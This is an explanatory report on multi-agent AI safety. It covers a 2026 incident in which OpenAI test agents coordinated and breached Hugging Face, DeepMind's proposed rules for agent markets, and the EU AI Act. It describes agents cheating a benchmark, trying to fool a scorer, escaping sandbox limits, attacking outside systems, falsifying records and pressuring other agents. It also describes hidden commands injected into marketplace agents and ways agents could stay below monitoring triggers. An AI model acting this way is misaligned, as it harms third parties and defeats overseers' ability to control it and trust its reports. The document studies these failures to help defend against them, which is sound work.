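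Rewriting old code in a safer language can remove thousands of memory errors without anyone having to find and report each one. Most of the flaws for which Anthropic has published official vulnerability records are of this type, which DARPA's TRACTOR project aims to eliminate. Rewriting takes longer than patching and can introduce new mistakes, so it won't clear this year's backlog.

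## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by a group of OpenAI test agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when about 700 of the agents in the test attacked Hugging Face, a real company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. Each agent had a single exercise to solve and a limited budget, so each was nominally close to what Drexler called a bounded service.

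### How the attack became known

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained a break-in by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later. Hugging Face pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events from one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

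Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the fullest account of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove non-public information. They state that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

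Most of the dates below come from their investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents start using unauthorised message boards during training |
| 26 June | Agents take control of an internal system that supplies them with software |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents causes an outage, and OpenAI investigates and replaces the system |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests |
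| 8 July | Agents in the new tests set up another message board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

### What the agents were after

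The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to obtain a secret string, called the flag. Under its instructions, any other method counts as a failure. The intended method cannot work for an estimated 30–40% of the programs.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox and with no permitted way to contact the others. Many of the agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some came across traces of other agents. One agent left a message asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

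Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the motive was slightly different. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an AI system would read through their work and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find records on Hugging Face that would reveal how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

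As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

Words like "hoped" are shorthand for what the models wrote when reasoning through their actions beforehand. The investigators read this reasoning, which may not fully explain the behaviour. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined because they expected the results to be useful to many agents and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part.

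About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but OpenAI had switched off the model's cyber filters for the test.

### What tests of single agents had missed

Testing an agent alone shows what it can do with its own time and tools. Agents that communicate can do more, partly because they can use each other's discoveries. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a useful discovery. A developer who tests 100 agents separately has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one makes it is about 70%, and if they share a message board, the others can have it minutes later.

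OpenAI had limited how long each agent could run, but agents could also keep a project going past that limit by handing it on. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget. The newcomer then handed out hundreds of assignments. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with this one coordinator.

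Agents in the group also took risks that would make little sense for an agent working alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercise because the results would be useful to the others. Some acted as recruiters and looked for agents with little budget left. They also pressured agents that already expected to be disqualified, arguing that those agents had nothing to lose.

Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is plausible given the records, but nobody has tested it. A proper test would be to give one agent, or 1,200 agents kept strictly apart, the same total budget as the group and see how far they got in a harmless simulation.

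Accounts of the attack can also overstate how organised the group was. Agents duplicated each other's work, got into conflicts and impersonated one another. The writer Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute between people who see the beginnings of a machine civilisation in these events and security specialists who see an ordinary failure in a badly set-up test. The evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because there is too much of it for people to read. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They found that the model, which was itself one of the two under investigation, made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified small parts of the record as experiments. The numbers of agents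 and messages are therefore more reliable than any account of how well the agents cooperated.

Testing agents one at a time would still have revealed something, because an agent that looks for a way to cheat when its exercise is impossible will do so even when alone. OpenAI had also seen agents communicate during training two months earlier, so it had evidence that they could act as a group. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing the company's own technical report, that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

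### The case for studying groups and their surroundings

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, a Noema essay by Bariach and Harry Law (2026), argues that alignment research has concentrated too much on one model at a time. Bariach and Law imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten keep fishing and come home with a full catch. If those ten go unpunished, fewer captains will turn back next time. Human captains face fines and a bad reputation, but AI agents have few such restraints.

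They conclude that developers and governments should invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves, because aligned agents may not behave well as a group and no real environment will contain only aligned agents.

The attack on Hugging Face is poor evidence for the first reason because the agents were not individually well behaved. Many had set out to cheat before they found the message board, and those that joined the attack had recognised that it was wrong. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied are a much better example, since each did exactly what its owner wanted and customers still paid too much.

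The second reason fits better. At least one agent concluded that another was acting maliciously and refused to take part, but the attack went ahead without it. A few more refusals would have changed little while hundreds of other agents could continue. The agents' environment also determined how far the cheating went. Without a shared system, the same models given the same impossible exercises would each have had to cheat alone.

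The conditions in OpenAI's test were nearly the opposite of those under which Drexler expected AI systems to find collusion difficult. Almost all the agents ran on one model. They had the same goal, several days to pursue it, and a shared record of what each had tried. The incident therefore doesn't refute his argument, but it also doesn't refute the objection that copies of one general model make poor checks on each other. It is weak evidence of how agents that belong to competing companies will behave.

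### Christiano's case for starting with training

In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano attributed the problem to how developers train their models. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and founded the Alignment Research Center. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking only for himself.

His argument begins with how developers train a model, which is by rewarding results that score well. Sometimes the easiest way to score well isn't what the developer wanted, and training then reinforces a trick. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026), compares it to a pupil who gets hold of the answers instead of learning the material, and reports that Christiano presented the Hugging Face case as a warning sign of this kind.

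Christiano argues that models sometimes respond to punishment for cheating by cheating more cleverly. Suppose a grader catches eight tricks out of ten. Training will discourage those eight, but the other two will still earn full marks, so the remaining cheating is the kind the grader misses. Testing has a similar weakness. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his observation that AI systems can tell when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

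Christiano thinks that a system pursuing a high score may come to treat people who might interfere as an obstacle. According to Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures for 80,000 Hours, Christiano's view is that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of a takeover within three years. He puts it at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but acknowledges that no quantitative model supports any such number.

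The attack supports the early steps of this argument much better than the last one. Agents went to extraordinary lengths to get a pass mark. But whenever Wijk and colleagues found agents reasoning about falsifying records, the aim was to trick the automated scorer, never a person. And when Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. An agent fighting for control would presumably not have waited. Christiano could reply that more capable systems may behave differently, and one incident can't settle that.

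Even the link to training is partly an inference. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose, so nobody outside OpenAI has traced it to particular rewards. METR wants independent researchers to investigate this after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to ask whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would address the cause.

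### A training fault that appears only in groups

Score-seeking alone doesn't easily explain why an agent would spoil its own exercise to help agents it didn't know. Agents that had already given up on passing lost nothing by doing this, but others had something to lose. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases.

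Redwood Research has described how training agents to work together could backfire. A developer that wants agents to divide up large jobs rewards them for doing what other agents ask. If a model meets almost no other agents in training except those it is rewarded for helping, it may learn to treat every agent as a colleague or a manager. A misbehaving agent could then get its help just by asking.

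Another hypothesis, from *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, is that messages from hundreds of near-identical agents pushed each newcomer to identify with the group. Language models can regard themselves as a single running copy, a character or a whole family of models, and the conversation they are in can shift this quite easily.

Either explanation would partly reconcile the two readings. The fault would lie in the general model, where Christiano looks for it, but a test of one agent would never reveal it because other agents have to trigger it. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If Redwood is right, developers should include untrustworthy agents in training and reward the model for refusing them. If the group's messages changed how the agents saw themselves, that training might fail when an agent meets several hundred copies of itself, and keeping copies apart would be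 safer. Researchers could compare the two explanations by placing a new agent among a few strangers in one simulation and among many copies of itself in another.

### Other breaches in 2026

Anthropic's models also breached outside organisations during tests in 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model got into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press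 Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Failures at two developers are hard to blame on one careless team or one odd research model. OpenAI's September case involved a single agent, so a breach doesn't require a large group, although a group may make one much worse.

### Which safety work would have helped

Better containment would have prevented the attack whatever the agents' motives were. OpenAI tried to improve it after the outage in early July. The company paused some tests, fixed the weakness it had found and replaced the affected system, which erased the old message board. Within 20 hours of the restart, agents were communicating again. They were still connected to the same kind of shared system, with impossible exercises and several days to look for another weakness. Giving each agent its own system would have cost more but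 removed this whole class of problem.

Monitoring could have caught the problem when containment failed. Agents that work alone should send each other no messages, so an alarm would only have had to detect that messages existed, without interpreting them. The first ones appeared about two and a half days before the agents found their first way into Hugging Face's systems. This check works only on channels that somebody thinks to watch, and the agents used several, but most of the traffic went through one system, which had caused an outage days earlier. Monitoring would also have required someone with the authority to stop an expensive test at once, since OpenAI had already failed to act on earlier signs.

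The easiest measure would have been for OpenAI to remove the impossible exercises from the test, or to give credit to an agent that correctly reported that its exercise had no solution. Either change would have eliminated most of the reason to cheat. The agents would still have had a tendency to cheat, however, and customers will give agents impossible tasks too.

Alignment work addresses that tendency. A model that reliably stopped and reported the problem would have been safe even in an insecure test environment, and it would stay safe in a customer's office, where nobody builds a sandbox as strong as a laboratory's. But reliability has to be very high when so many agents are running. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents and 99.9% had behaved well, 30 would still have looked for a way to cheat. The other 29,970 would have refused to help them, which might have kept the incident small. It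 is uncertain whether researchers can make models this reliable. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview recorded after the lectures, summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Hugging Face's own security staff limited the harm by detecting the intruders, locking them out and telling the public. This domain-specific work didn't require knowing who had sent the agents or why. Luck seems to have helped too. A large share of the agents had stopped the day before, so many of them at once that Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down. By then the agents had reached private records and code, and nobody knows what they would have done with more time.

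Research on groups of agents would mainly have changed how seriously OpenAI took the first messages. A company that expects agents to pool discoveries and pass work to each other will treat a message board as an emergency, rather than the curiosity it may seem to a company that thinks about agents one at a time. Rules for how agents should trade and negotiate, such as those Google DeepMind has proposed for markets of agents, would have helped less, because these agents had no permission to contact each other at all.

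Governance would probably have come too late to prevent this attack, but it matters for the next one. For five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, nobody publicly identified the attacker. Outside investigators had access because OpenAI invited them, and they could not examine the company's safeguards, its planned fixes or the model's training. A law could require prompt notice to victims and access for independent investigators. Aviation authorities, for comparison, don't need an airline's invitation to investigate a crash. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. METR estimates that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, which is a long time in this field. Without a full investigation, though, OpenAI and its competitors can only guess which part of the training to change.

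## Google DeepMind's plan for markets of AI agents

Unlike OpenAI's test agents, many AI agents will need to contact each other, because companies are building them to shop, negotiate and hire other agents on their owners' behalf. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by five Google DeepMind researchers, proposes rules for the markets where such agents would meet.

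Tomašev and colleagues base their plan on the hypothesis that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely perform, may first appear in a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. They call this patchwork AGI. Most safety research assumes instead that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release. If patchwork AGI emerges without anyone deliberately building it, no one will test it, and people might not notice it.

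### A financial report by four agents

In Google DeepMind's example, agent A has to produce a financial analysis. It asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to look for trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

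Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks mainly for economic reasons. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised one might still cost slightly less. Developers also specialise agents by giving a model instructions and tools for one kind of work, which may make it worse at others. Shared protocols, such as Google's Agent2Agent, make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but if the cost falls to almost nothing, it may grow faster than anyone can build protections for it.

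People may therefore use many agents because they are cheap. But patchwork AGI also requires the group to do things that the best single agent can't, and the evidence that groups can do this is mixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a game-planning task where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Adding agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

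Larger teams don't reliably do better either. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises and then falls as agents join, while doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the amount of text they process. On logic and algebra problems, the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, was about 27% lower with eight agents than with one.

Both experiments used small teams, and Kim and colleagues held the total budget fixed. A network of agents with different owners could put far more computing power into a problem than any one customer would buy. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that every large group of agents will become generally capable, but they don't rule out that some will.

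### How anyone would notice

A developer can test a single model once it is complete, but a network of agents has no obvious moment of completion. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Operators would track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would also map which agents exchange information, because a stable cluster with heavy traffic might be what the paper calls an "intelligence core".

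These signs would be hard to interpret. A retailer's agent and its three main suppliers' agents would also form a stable cluster with heavy traffic. Somebody would have to test every member separately to establish that none could do a task alone, and agents may join, leave or copy themselves at any time. The main sign of collective ability can also disappear because single models improve. If next year's model can write the financial report by itself, the four agents no longer show that sign, even though they are as capable as before. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the change may be gradual, and suggest watching trends as well as thresholds.

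### Insulating the market

The plan has four layers: market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. It responds to dangers that Hammond and colleagues described in their report on multi-agent risks. They warned of conflict, collusion, unstable feedback between agents, goals that emerge only in groups of agents, and security weaknesses that arise when agents connect.

Market design is the most detailed layer, and its first measure is insulation. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check their code, payments and messages before they affected the outside world. These controls should stop dangerous abilities from getting out and prevent outsiders from manipulating the agents.

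Insulation also makes agents much less useful. An AI travel agent needs to book real trains, but any channel it uses to do so is also a possible way out of the insulated market. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem and don't claim to have solved it. They recommend starting with narrow uses that are easy to control.

Human checks quickly become impractical as the number of actions grows. If agents propose 10,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, the market needs about 42 full-time reviewers. At a million actions a day, it needs more than 4,000. Tired reviewers may also approve almost everything. Secure environments are also hard to build. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out of theirs in July.

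Businesses may also stay out of the designed markets. The hypothesis is about networks that form spontaneously, but most of the protections exist only inside a designed market. A company that can connect its agents over the ordinary internet, without gateways or reviewers, has little reason to join a slower and more expensive market unless a law or its customers require it.

### Rewarding safe agents

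Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues want to counter this with safety certificates that let an agent charge more. They also propose taxes on harm to others. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the text repeated what was already there, because duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for everyone. A tiny charge on each message would discourage agents from flooding others with offers.

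No real market has tried this combination, but a simulation by Microsoft shows one difficulty. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, created up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by a language model. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has outdoor seating. It searches, exchanges messages with restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as follows:

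customer's gain = value of the purchase − price paid

A purchase is worth twice the average price to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the dish costs $11 on average, a customer who pays $11 gains $11 when the meal is right and loses $11 when the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating they required.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered the total gain further. With 100 results instead of three, it fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

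The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Every model chose it in at least 60% of cases, and some always did. Businesses gained a 10- to 30-fold advantage by answering first. In such a market, an agent that spends a few extra seconds on safety checks could lose most of its customers. A certificate wouldn't help, because buyers rarely compare offers.

The marketplace could remove this advantage by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together. The strongest models showed almost no preference for businesses near the top of search results, so they might compare simultaneous offers fairly. That would need testing. Newer models would also need testing, since they may wait for more offers before choosing than the models of 2025 did.

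### Deposits and contracts

Agents may also gain by cheating each other. Under the plan, an agent would have to put down a deposit before taking on a task with serious consequences, and would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Software contracts would release payment only when the work met the agreed terms.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts and three other mechanisms on six language models in four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Without any mechanism, every model defected. The table gives the payoffs from the experiment, then those under a simple contract that makes a player who defects pay 2 to one who cooperates.

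| Your choice | Other player's choice | Your payoff | Your payoff with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defects | 0 | 2 |
| Defect | Defects | 1 | 1 |

Without the contract, an agent earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The contract makes cooperating pay 1 more instead, so even a completely selfish agent should cooperate.

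Contracts and mediators were among the most effective mechanisms in the experiment. A mediator is a third party that announces its strategy in advance and then chooses on behalf of any player who delegates to it. Repeated play with the same partner also produced cooperation, but much of it disappeared when partners changed, as they constantly would in a large market. Cooperation increased under these mechanisms when the researchers simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. This suggests that competition wouldn't necessarily make the mechanisms less effective.

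The same tools can help a cartel. Two sellers tempted to undercut each other also face a prisoner's dilemma, and a contract that fined whoever cut prices first would solve it by keeping prices high for their customers. Somebody must therefore decide which contracts the market will enforce. Tomašev and colleagues also want software to search for price-fixing and circular trades, but competing programs can keep prices high without any agreement for the software to find.

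Deposits must be large when detection is poor. If an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating and the overseer catches half of all cheats, the deposit must exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If the overseer catches one in ten, the deposit must exceed $10,000, which may exclude honest small businesses. An agent could also escape a bad reputation by registering again under a new name. The plan therefore gives each agent a permanent cryptographic identity linked to its legal owner.

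### Limits on sudden growth

Other market rules are meant to stop errors or new abilities from spreading too quickly. Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would respond to a sudden rise in transactions or to one group taking an unusual share of resources. They might start by limiting how often certain agents can act and escalate to pausing all nonessential activity. The market would also have separate sections, so an agent that runs code couldn't directly call one that holds private data. If an agent suddenly improved or began creating many others, the system would isolate it and restrict its computing power.

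Kim and colleagues' experiments support having checkpoints between agents. Errors multiplied about 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately with no one checking their results, but about fourfold in teams with a coordinator who checked them. The experiments tested ordinary mistakes in small teams, so they provide little evidence about whether an automatic pause would come in time to stop agents that were trying to avoid it. Such agents might keep their activity just below the limit that triggers a pause, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep some of the triggers secret and change them over time.

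### Entry requirements for each agent

In the second layer, an agent would have to meet minimum standards before it could trade. It should resist manipulation, leave records that people can check, and run in its own sandbox. Authorised people should be able to stop it, along with any work it has passed to other agents. It should also be aligned, though Tomašev and colleagues expect current methods to need changes because they mostly prepare a model to deal with people.

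This layer has the best experimental support. Bansal and colleagues let businesses cheat with invented awards, fake reviews, warnings that competitors' food was contaminated, and hidden commands to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to the business that used hidden commands. An entry test could have kept these models out of the market until they improved, although businesses would probably then invent new tricks.

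Some protections work even when the model doesn't recognise a trick. CaMeL, for example, restricts where information can go, so an agent fooled by a hidden command still can't send a customer's card number to a recipient the rules don't allow.

An agent's preferences matter too. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes simulated markets for services such as repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. With no liability rules, sellers that ran on a model's default settings or had selfish preferences tried to defraud customers whenever they could. Giving sellers a preference for fairness or for everyone's total benefit almost eliminated the fraud. Buyers' agents entered the market when prices were low and ignored the sellers' incentives to cheat. Alignment can therefore greatly reduce fraud in a market, but a dishonest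 business won't voluntarily choose an agent with fair preferences.

### Monitoring and regulation

The third layer is for failures that nobody anticipated. Software would monitor transactions and flows of information in real time, and trained people from several independent organisations could investigate and intervene. Other teams would attack the market to find weaknesses, testing whole groups of agents as well as individual ones. After an incident, investigators would use detailed logs to trace the harm to the decision that caused it.

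Like Lee, Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in being able to read the messages between the parts of a system. They argue that this could make a network easier to govern than a single AGI. But an agent's messages may not show why it sent them. There would also be far too many for people to read, so AI systems would do most of the monitoring, and researchers don't yet know how well weaker systems can supervise stronger ones.

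Regulation, the fourth layer, deals with harm for which nobody is clearly responsible. Suppose the four agents' financial report is wrong because agent C misread a company's revenue, and a customer loses money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents somewhat like a company, which is liable as a whole. But a company lasts and owns assets, while these four agents may separate once the report is done. That makes the plan's other proposal, insurance, more important. Insurers could refuse to cover badly protected agents and charge risky ones more, but they would have few past claims to base prices on.

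The plan would also tax or inspect groups that gain too much computing power, and coordinate standards between countries so that dangerous agents can't move to one with lenient rules. This requires central institutions, including a directory of every agent's identity. Whoever controlled the directory could expel competitors or protect a harmful agent, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful company or the network itself might take it over. They support this layer of the plan mostly by analogy with company law and financial regulation, not with experience of agents.

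### Whether the layers fail independently

Tomašev and colleagues say their layers would be robust if the failures of each were largely uncorrelated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this condition matters by comparing two extreme cases. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and do so independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the risk remains 10%, the same as with one protection.

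Even a small overlap in what the layers miss can let many more attacks through. If each of four layers misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets through. If 2% of attacks exploit a weakness that all four layers share, at least 2% get through, which is at least 200 times as many.

Tests of language models suggest that such overlap is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and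 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the answers may have leaked into the models' training data, which could distort these figures.

AI judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) describe a judge from the Qwen family that marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, with 51% correct against 41%. The bias remained across nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

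The plan relies on AI in every layer except regulation, so a weakness shared by related models could undermine several layers. AI systems would judge whether an agent had fulfilled a contract, filter malicious messages, monitor the market and search for its weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem in software. If related models write, defend and test a program, the writer may introduce a flaw that the defender overlooks and the tester never checks for. Regulation wouldn't be fully independent either, because courts and insurers would rely on the market's own logs. An agent that falsified those logs could mislead the monitors, the reputation system and the investigators at once.

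Dung and Mai conclude that a protection that fails in different situations from the others can be more useful than a stronger one that fails in the same situations. They studied seven alignment methods, not markets, and call their analysis exploratory, but the principle also applies to markets of AI agents. Spending limits, deposits and legal ownership don't depend on a model's judgement at the moment of an attack, so they should complement AI monitors better than another AI monitor would. Researchers could check this by collecting attacks that got past one protection and measuring how many also got past the next.

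### How far to trust simulated markets

Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from simulations, which are expensive to run. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), which tested reputation systems for weaknesses, used GPT-4o for every buyer and seller, whereas a real market would contain many different models. The paper also explains that such studies typically report only a few runs for each condition, so chance could affect their results considerably.

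*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) reports a case study in which much of the large apparent benefit of safeguards in a simulated market depended on how the researchers had set up the software around the agents. Strengthening the sellers' incentives didn't steadily increase their profits, so the sellers may not have been pursuing profit in the way the experiment assumed. When the researchers replaced them with simple scripted sellers, the safeguards increased the total benefit to buyers and sellers only if the sellers' behaviour destroyed value. Otherwise, the safeguards only moved money between the two groups or reduced the total. A market operator who looked only at customers' savings might therefore adopt a rule that made the market as a whole worse off.

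### The $10 million fund

Better simulations are one aim of a fund that DeepMind and its partners announced on 11 June 2026. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) offers up to $10 million to academic and independent researchers around the world. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, which manages the applications, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. They asked for proposals in four areas:

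- realistic test environments, including virtual marketplaces
- research on how abilities and failures emerge in groups of agents
- stress tests of systems for identity, reputation and commitments
- methods to monitor groups of agents in use and limit the harm they do

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists *Distributional AGI Safety* and the report by Hammond and colleagues among the papers that inspired it. The foundation expects companies to solve some multi-agent safety problems for commercial reasons and wants the fund to cover the rest, particularly risks among agents with different owners. A single company can't easily study those risks because it controls only its own agents.

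Grants last one or two years. Smaller ones provide up to $300,000 and larger ones up to $1 million. The fund could pay for ten of the largest, which is little for work on this scale. Just analysing the records of the Hugging Face attack cost more in computing than a smaller grant would provide.

Applications closed on 8 August, less than three weeks after OpenAI said its agents had carried out that attack and before the independent investigation appeared. Applicants therefore had little chance to use the best available evidence about a real group of agents. The partners planned to choose recipients in autumn 2026, so most results will probably arrive in 2027 or 2028.

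### If a single model becomes general first

Better models may make the hypothesis outdated. Tomašev and colleagues supported it partly by pointing out that single agents couldn't complete long tasks, writing that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, a range its tasks can't measure reliably. If the 45% ceiling that Kim and colleagues found for agent teams holds for newer models, better models will also leave fewer tasks on which a team helps.

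Patchwork AGI could still come first, because the agents in a network also run on models and improve as those models do. Many agents will also stay in use because they are cheap, even if one expensive model can do everything they do. In that case the network might not be the most capable system, but its agents could still collude, spread errors or deceive each other's owners.

Some parts of the plan would therefore remain more useful than others. Secure identities, clear liability and resistance to malicious messages are useful whenever agents with different owners deal with each other, whether or not any are generally intelligent. Searching for an intelligence core would matter much less if general ability arrived inside one model. Market incentives would also weaken if that model were far ahead of the rest, because customers who disliked its behaviour would have no comparable alternative,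 and its owner could afford to lose any deposit that smaller competitors could pay.

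## The EU AI Act: rules for uses and rules for general models

The regulatory layer of Google DeepMind's plan is only a proposal, but the European Union already has a law that applies both to AI agents and to the general models behind them. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI. That draft did not cover general models. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13*, they were added after generative AI spread rapidly.

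The Act therefore has one set of rules that depends on what people use a system for, and another that applies to general models regardless of how people use them.

### Rules for uses

The Act bans some uses of AI outright. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), which reproduces the original text, lists them. For example, nobody may use AI to predict from personality alone that a person will commit a crime, or build a face-recognition database by scraping photographs from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

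A ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), extends the ban beyond apps made for this purpose. A company that sells a general image tool also breaks the ban if users can predictably produce such images and the company has no adequate safeguards, so a rule about one use can force changes to a general product.

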